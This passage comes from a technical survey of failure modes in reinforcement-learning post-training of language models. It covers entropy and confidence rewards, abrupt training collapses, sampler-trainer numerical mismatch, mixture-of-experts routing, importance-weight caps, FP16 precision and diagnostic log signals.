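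As a remedy, the first paper replaces the sampled number with a differentiable readout, so training can adjust confidence directly instead of through a reward for sampled text. On mathematics and programming, it reports the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compares. The second paper adds supervised training before reinforcement learning to give the model a broad, well-calibrated range of confidence values. This improved calibration on 16 benchmarks with several reinforcement-learning methods.

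Some evidence suggests that models already contain the information needed for calibration. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training mainly changes how a model puts an existing internal signal into words. After training, the model expressed low confidence on most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

### Rewarding confidence itself

Some methods instead reward the model for being certain, and use no answer labels. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used negative entropy as the only reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, this matched GRPO and RLOO trained with 60,000 labelled examples on most mathematics and programming tests, and beat them on some. The method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* rewards answers that agree in meaning, and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's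 accuracy in mathematics from 33.7% to 51.6%.

Such gains are possible because a capable model's most likely answer is often right. Suppose a policy answers correctly 60% of the time on seven of ten problems and 20% of the time on the other three, where its most likely answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, average accuracy rises to 70%, although it has learned nothing new about any problem. Accuracy on the three hard problems falls from 20% to zero.

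How well entropy rewards work depends on the starting model. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy rewards raised its MATH accuracy from 40.6% to at most 41.6%, while RLOO with labels raised it to 52.0%. On a task that required predicting individual people's values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

Some of the early gains may have little to do with confidence. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, discusses an earlier finding that rewarding higher entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 performance by 27.4%. If rewarding either higher or lower entropy helps, part of the gain probably comes from something simpler, such as learning the answer format. Contamination of the training data with test problems could also explain some of the gain, although *One-shot Entropy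 Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in a 7B model pretrained on data cleaned of test problems, using a single unlabelled example and about ten updates.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, followed such training for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the *DAPO* problems and rewarded each response that matched the group's most common answer. Accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of training with correct labels, but later fell while the reward kept rising. They also tuned five confidence rewards, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

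The failures depended on the reward:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short. At 0.3 nats per token, a 10-token response has a probability of about 5%, while a 100-token response has one of about one in ten trillion.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. Adding 900 perfectly predictable tokens to 100 tokens that average 0.3 nats lowers the average to 0.03.
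- Rewarding agreement, or next-token distributions far from uniform, caused a slower decline.

He, Zuo and colleagues prove that with the agreement reward, the policy converges to whichever answer was most common at the start. The proof assumes that this answer stays the most common and that its probability rises at every step. The second assumption is too weak for the conclusion, because a probability can keep rising without approaching 100%. The theorem also cannot explain the late decline, since under its assumptions accuracy in the example above would end at 70%. Accuracy can rise and then fall only if the most common answers become less accurate, which the first assumption rules out.

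Training on single problems shows the amplification more directly. In 25 runs, each on one MATH500 problem, the model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong in only three. In the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial answer. Yet training on six problems where the favoured response was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two unrelated problems. The benefit can therefore come from a general sharpening of the policy rather than from anything in the training problems.

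Training on confidence succeeds early and fails later because confidence is a useful stand-in for correctness only while the two are correlated, and the training does nothing to maintain that correlation. Correct labels maintain it because they make confident wrong answers less likely rather than more likely. Confidence rewards also make agreement among sampled answers useless as a warning sign, since a policy that always gives the same answer produces complete agreement whether that answer is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, so confidence rewards may be safer for brief adaptation to a particular task.

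In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward each response according to how likely it is under a second model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to follow open-ended instructions, and AI judges preferred its responses to the original model's 71.4% of the time. Rewarding the model's own low entropy instead gave 58.0%. Using a second model with random weights gave 55.8%, so only the gain above that level reflects the second model's knowledge. The policy could still learn the second model's mistakes, and the experiments did not include long training runs, where confidence rewards have failed.

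## Sudden failures of training runs

When entropy collapses, a run usually stops improving but keeps the accuracy it has gained, so the model is still usable. This happened in Jin and colleagues' GRPO run with four updates per batch. In an abrupt failure, accuracy falls within a few hundred steps, sometimes to near zero. Further training does not restore it, so the trainer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

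The loss of solution strategies is one proposed cause of abrupt failure. Two others are easier to observe in a training log: groups in which every response is wrong, and a mismatch between the software that samples responses and the software that computes gradients.

### A run that stopped finishing its answers

Yu, Li and Wu compared training methods in twelve runs, one of which failed abruptly. That run trained Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov, which removes the gradient of some of the tokens whose updates would lower entropy most. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share containing a boxed final answer, which a response needs to earn any reward, fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

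Around the time of the failure, rewards did not vary within groups in most updates. When every response in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero. Without a finished, correct response to compare with the others, the optimiser receives no signal that finishing would be better.

If the policy had the same pass rate on every training problem, about 98% of groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones at a pass rate of 60.8%, but only 1.6% would at a pass rate of 0.2%. At the lower rate, a trainer who discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling, as in *DAPO*, would need about 63 prompts for each usable group.

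A zero advantage doesn't push the policy in any direction, so it can explain why the run did not recover but not why it failed. It is also unclear whether Clip-Cov caused the failure, because this was a single run and Clip-Cov did well on the 3B model.

When all rewards are equal, a KL penalty still has a gradient, which would pull the policy back towards a reference model that finishes its answers. An entropy bonus also has a gradient, but it would only make the responses more random. Clip-Cov can only remove gradients, so it cannot help the policy recover.

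Uniform groups can be common even before reinforcement learning begins. Li, Cai and colleagues sampled four attempts at each of 1,376 command-line tasks from a fine-tuned model, and all four attempts received the same reward on 61% of the tasks. They therefore trained only on tasks with mixed results, but the gradient norm (the overall size of an update's gradient) still approached zero late in training with both GRPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares actions taken from the same state.

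### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most systems generate responses with a fast inference program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training program, such as FSDP. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0.

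Most differences are tiny, but they add up over a response. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities for each token typically differ by 0.02 nats. If the differences are random, they partly cancel, and over 10,000 tokens they add up to about 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 nats. The two programs' probabilities for the whole response then differ by a factor of about 7. If the differences all have the same sign, they add up to 200 nats.

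The mismatch also biases the gradient. Suppose the sampler gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the trainer gives them 0.88 and 0.12, and both tokens have the same advantage. If the samples came from the trainer's distribution, the average gradient on the likely token's logit would be 0.88 × 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.88 = 0. With samples from the sampler, it is 0.90 × 0.12 − 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.02, multiplied by the advantage. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this term the drift. It moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's where the expected advantage is positive and away from them where it is negative.

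*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best evidence that a mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities can ruin a run by itself. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM while keeping the rest of the training the same. With one update per batch on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534.

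With GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities in GRPO's ratio, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero around step 1,665. When the sampler supplied those probabilities instead, reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in further runs with two other random seeds and with a Llama model.

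### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router in each expert layer sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The choice is all-or-nothing, so a tiny rounding difference can select a different expert and change everything computed after it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the differences between the training and inference programs for an MoE model and an ordinary dense one. Most differences were small in both models, but the MoE model also had some very large ones, which became more common as the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

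They express the disagreement as a difference ε in log-odds. If the trainer gives a sampled token probability *p*, its probability divided by the sampler's is

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

A disagreement of ε = 1 gives *k* = 1.86 at *p* = 0.5 but only 1.02 at *p* = 0.99. The same numerical error therefore distorts uncertain tokens much more than confident ones.

According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), a weight update can also change routing, activating different experts for the same text, which makes GRPO's token ratios fluctuate drastically. An earlier remedy, Routing Replay, reuses the old policy's expert choices during training, but it requires extra memory and communication and can limit what the model learns.

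### Truncated importance weights

Importance weighting multiplies each token's gradient by *k*, the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's, so that tokens the sampler produces too often count less. Rare tokens can get very large weights, so truncated importance sampling caps them. With a cap of 2, a token with probability 0.15 under the trainer and 0.10 under the sampler keeps its weight of 1.5, while a token with probabilities 0.05 and 0.01 gets a weight of 2 instead of 5. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues) reports that truncated importance sampling stabilises training even when the sampler uses heavily compressed model weights.

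Token weights correct for the mismatch in the probability of the next token, but not in the probability of having reached that point in the text. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed using the ratio for the whole response and discarding responses whose ratio is too large. This is less biased but noisier, because the ratio for the whole response is the product of the ratios for every token. In the VeXact experiments, capping token weights and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch came closest to the run without mismatch.

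A cap that is too low can leave a model worse than it was before training. Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on school mathematics problems. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 28.9% to 31.4% with a cap of 2, but fell to 8.9% with a cap of 1.13. Their own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps *k* at 1 + 2.3(1 − *p*), which is 2.15 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. With CIS, the model averaged 34.8%.

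### FP16 instead of BF16

Greater numerical precision reduces the rounding errors that cause the mismatch. Most trainers store numbers in BF16, which has 7 bits for a number's digits. FP16 has 10, so its rounding is eight times finer. The next number after 1 is 1.00098 in FP16, compared with 1.0078 in BF16. But FP16 covers a much smaller range, so trainers using it multiply the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, then undo the scaling before the update.

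*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. Qi and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another before collapsing. Capping the token weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs collapsed too. Discarding responses with a large ratio prevented collapse, but training was slow and reached 95%. FP16 training reached 99%, even with a simple policy gradient and uncapped weights.

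Another of their tests supports the view that precision is the cause. Training was stable with BF16 in the trainer and 32-bit numbers in the sampler, though sampling took nearly three times as long. FP16 also prevented collapses in a LoRA run and in a 3B model from the Llama family, and it made MoE training more stable.

### GSPO's sequence-level ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces GRPO's token ratios with one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the notation of *HISPO* (2026), with *T<sub>i</sub>* tokens in response *i*,

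$$s_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/T_i}$$

The objective clips *s<sub>i</sub>* instead of each ρ, so it keeps or drops the reward gradient of a whole response at once.

Suppose one token in a wrong 1,000-token response has a ratio of 20 because the model switched experts, and all the others have a ratio of 1. GRPO does not clip ratios above 1 when the advantage is negative, so that token's gradient gets a weight of 20. Under GSPO, every token gets a weight of 20<sup>1/1000</sup> = 1.003. GSPO's averaging also makes the usual clip range of 0.2 far too wide, since log-probability would have to rise by an average of 0.18 nats per token to reach it.

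In GSPO, clipping whole responses may matter more than the importance weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using GSPO's clipping, with and without the weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO doesn't use the sampler's probabilities, so it doesn't correct the mismatch directly, but in the BF16 tests by Qi and colleagues it stayed stable for longer than GRPO with capped token weights.

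### Later comparisons

Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested the remedies on three MoE models, each trained on GSM8K with three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. IcePop ignores tokens whose *k* is outside a fixed interval.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
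| Capped token weights | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 made almost no difference here, and GSPO helped two models but not the third. Finer rounding makes the routers less likely to select different experts but doesn't rule it out. The uncorrected runs also finished above their starting accuracy, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent. GSM8K solutions are short, so differences had fewer tokens over which to accumulate than in the VeXact MoE run, where responses could be up to 20,480 tokens long.

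Different kinds of mismatch also need different corrections. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, once with a sampler compressed to 8-bit numbers and once with a stale sampler that kept the initial weights throughout. The corrections they tested included score centering, which subtracts the average gradient that causes the drift.

| Correction | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, stale sampler |
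|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped token weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with an up-to-date, uncompressed sampler reached 46.5%. The error from compression stayed near 0.02 nats per token, while the error from stale weights grew with every update. A biased update moves the trainer's weights further from the sampler's, which makes the next update more biased. Copying the current weights to the sampler stops this feedback.

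The mismatch can grow even when the sampler is up to date. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Precision* that it rises together with gradient noise as training continues. The paper's 2026 version reports that smaller updates suppress the mismatch and recommends lowering the learning rate on a schedule.

### Reports from practice

Published papers mostly describe runs that worked, but the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes failures in runs on one or a few GPUs. In one, a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30. In another, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which suggests a flaw in the reward. The ranking of models also changed when Verma expanded an evaluation from 36 samples to 500, so a small test set can make a sound run look like a failure or hide a real one.

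Low or falling entropy was not always a bad sign, as in Verma's search-agent run with Clip-Cov and the GTPO models described earlier.

In agent training, the direction of entropy alone is a poor indicator of failure. In the command-line experiments by Li, Cai and colleagues, GRPO's reward fell as its entropy rose. In the GiGPO run, entropy dropped sharply after a brief rise, and reward deteriorated even earlier.

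Rising entropy can also accompany better results. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained Qwen3-4B on terminal tasks, starting from two fine-tuned versions. One had learned only to imitate an agent's actions, and the other had also learned to predict the terminal's output. The second model's entropy was still rising late in training, but its responses became shorter and it finished with a higher reward than the first. It solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5.6% for the other model.

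### Which signals give warning

The mismatch was the most useful early warning sign. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, it grew before every collapse and stayed bounded in stable runs. Measuring it requires the trainer's probabilities for the sampled tokens. If the trainer does not already compute them, it needs an extra pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the computation for training, not counting sampling. Swift's *training inference mismatch* documentation describes a setting that logs the mismatch without correcting for it.

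One of the logged figures is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the importance weights *w* are spread:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}$$

The effective sample size, divided by the number of tokens, is 1 when all weights are equal. If 99 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 13, it falls to 0.47. Li, Zhou and Lan found that it dropped below one half at step 11 of a Qwen3-1.7B run with a stale sampler and capped weights. At the same step, the gap between this model and one trained on fresh samples first exceeded the normal gap between two models trained on fresh samples. By step 30, it was 152 times the normal gap. In this run, a threshold of one half would therefore have left time to act before most of the damage, but not before the damage began.

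KL was less reliable. In the VeXact paper's GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, KL between the current and old policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while reward was already falling. The trainer computes both sets of probabilities, so this KL doesn't measure disagreement between the trainer and the sampler. Li, Zhou and Lan also found that KL missed some collapses when it was measured on text from a stale sampler. Such text may not show how the current policy behaves when it generates its own.

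The gradient norm is often a late sign of failure. In the same GRPO run, it spiked after reward had begun to fall, and in the agent runs it approached zero when performance was already poor. In the Clip-Cov failure, response length and the share of responses with a final answer changed along with accuracy. The reported checkpoints are too far apart to show which changed first, but a trainer can log length and the share of answered responses at every step, long before the next benchmark test.

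The share of uniform groups is informative only if the log separates all-correct groups from all-wrong ones, because a rise in all-correct groups means the problems have become too easy, while a rise in all-wrong groups means the policy is failing.

Combining signals narrows down the fault. The pairings below come from a small number of runs, and it is unclear how often healthy runs also show them.

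| Pattern in the log | Likely fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, level accuracy, more all-correct groups | Stagnation | Add harder problems |
| Length at the limit, missing answers, more all-wrong groups | Policy no longer finishes its answers | Stop and reload a checkpoint |
| Growing mismatch, flat KL from old policy, falling reward | Numerical disagreement between sampler and trainer | Raise precision or correct the weights |
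| Effective sample size falling between weight copies | Stale sampler | Copy weights more often |
| Rising reward, falling test accuracy | Flawed reward | Read responses and check each part of the reward |
| Rising entropy, falling reward | Deteriorating policy | Check mismatch and length, then reload a checkpoint |

If validation scores fall without any of these patterns, resetting the reference model and the optimiser is another option, as in NVIDIA's runs.
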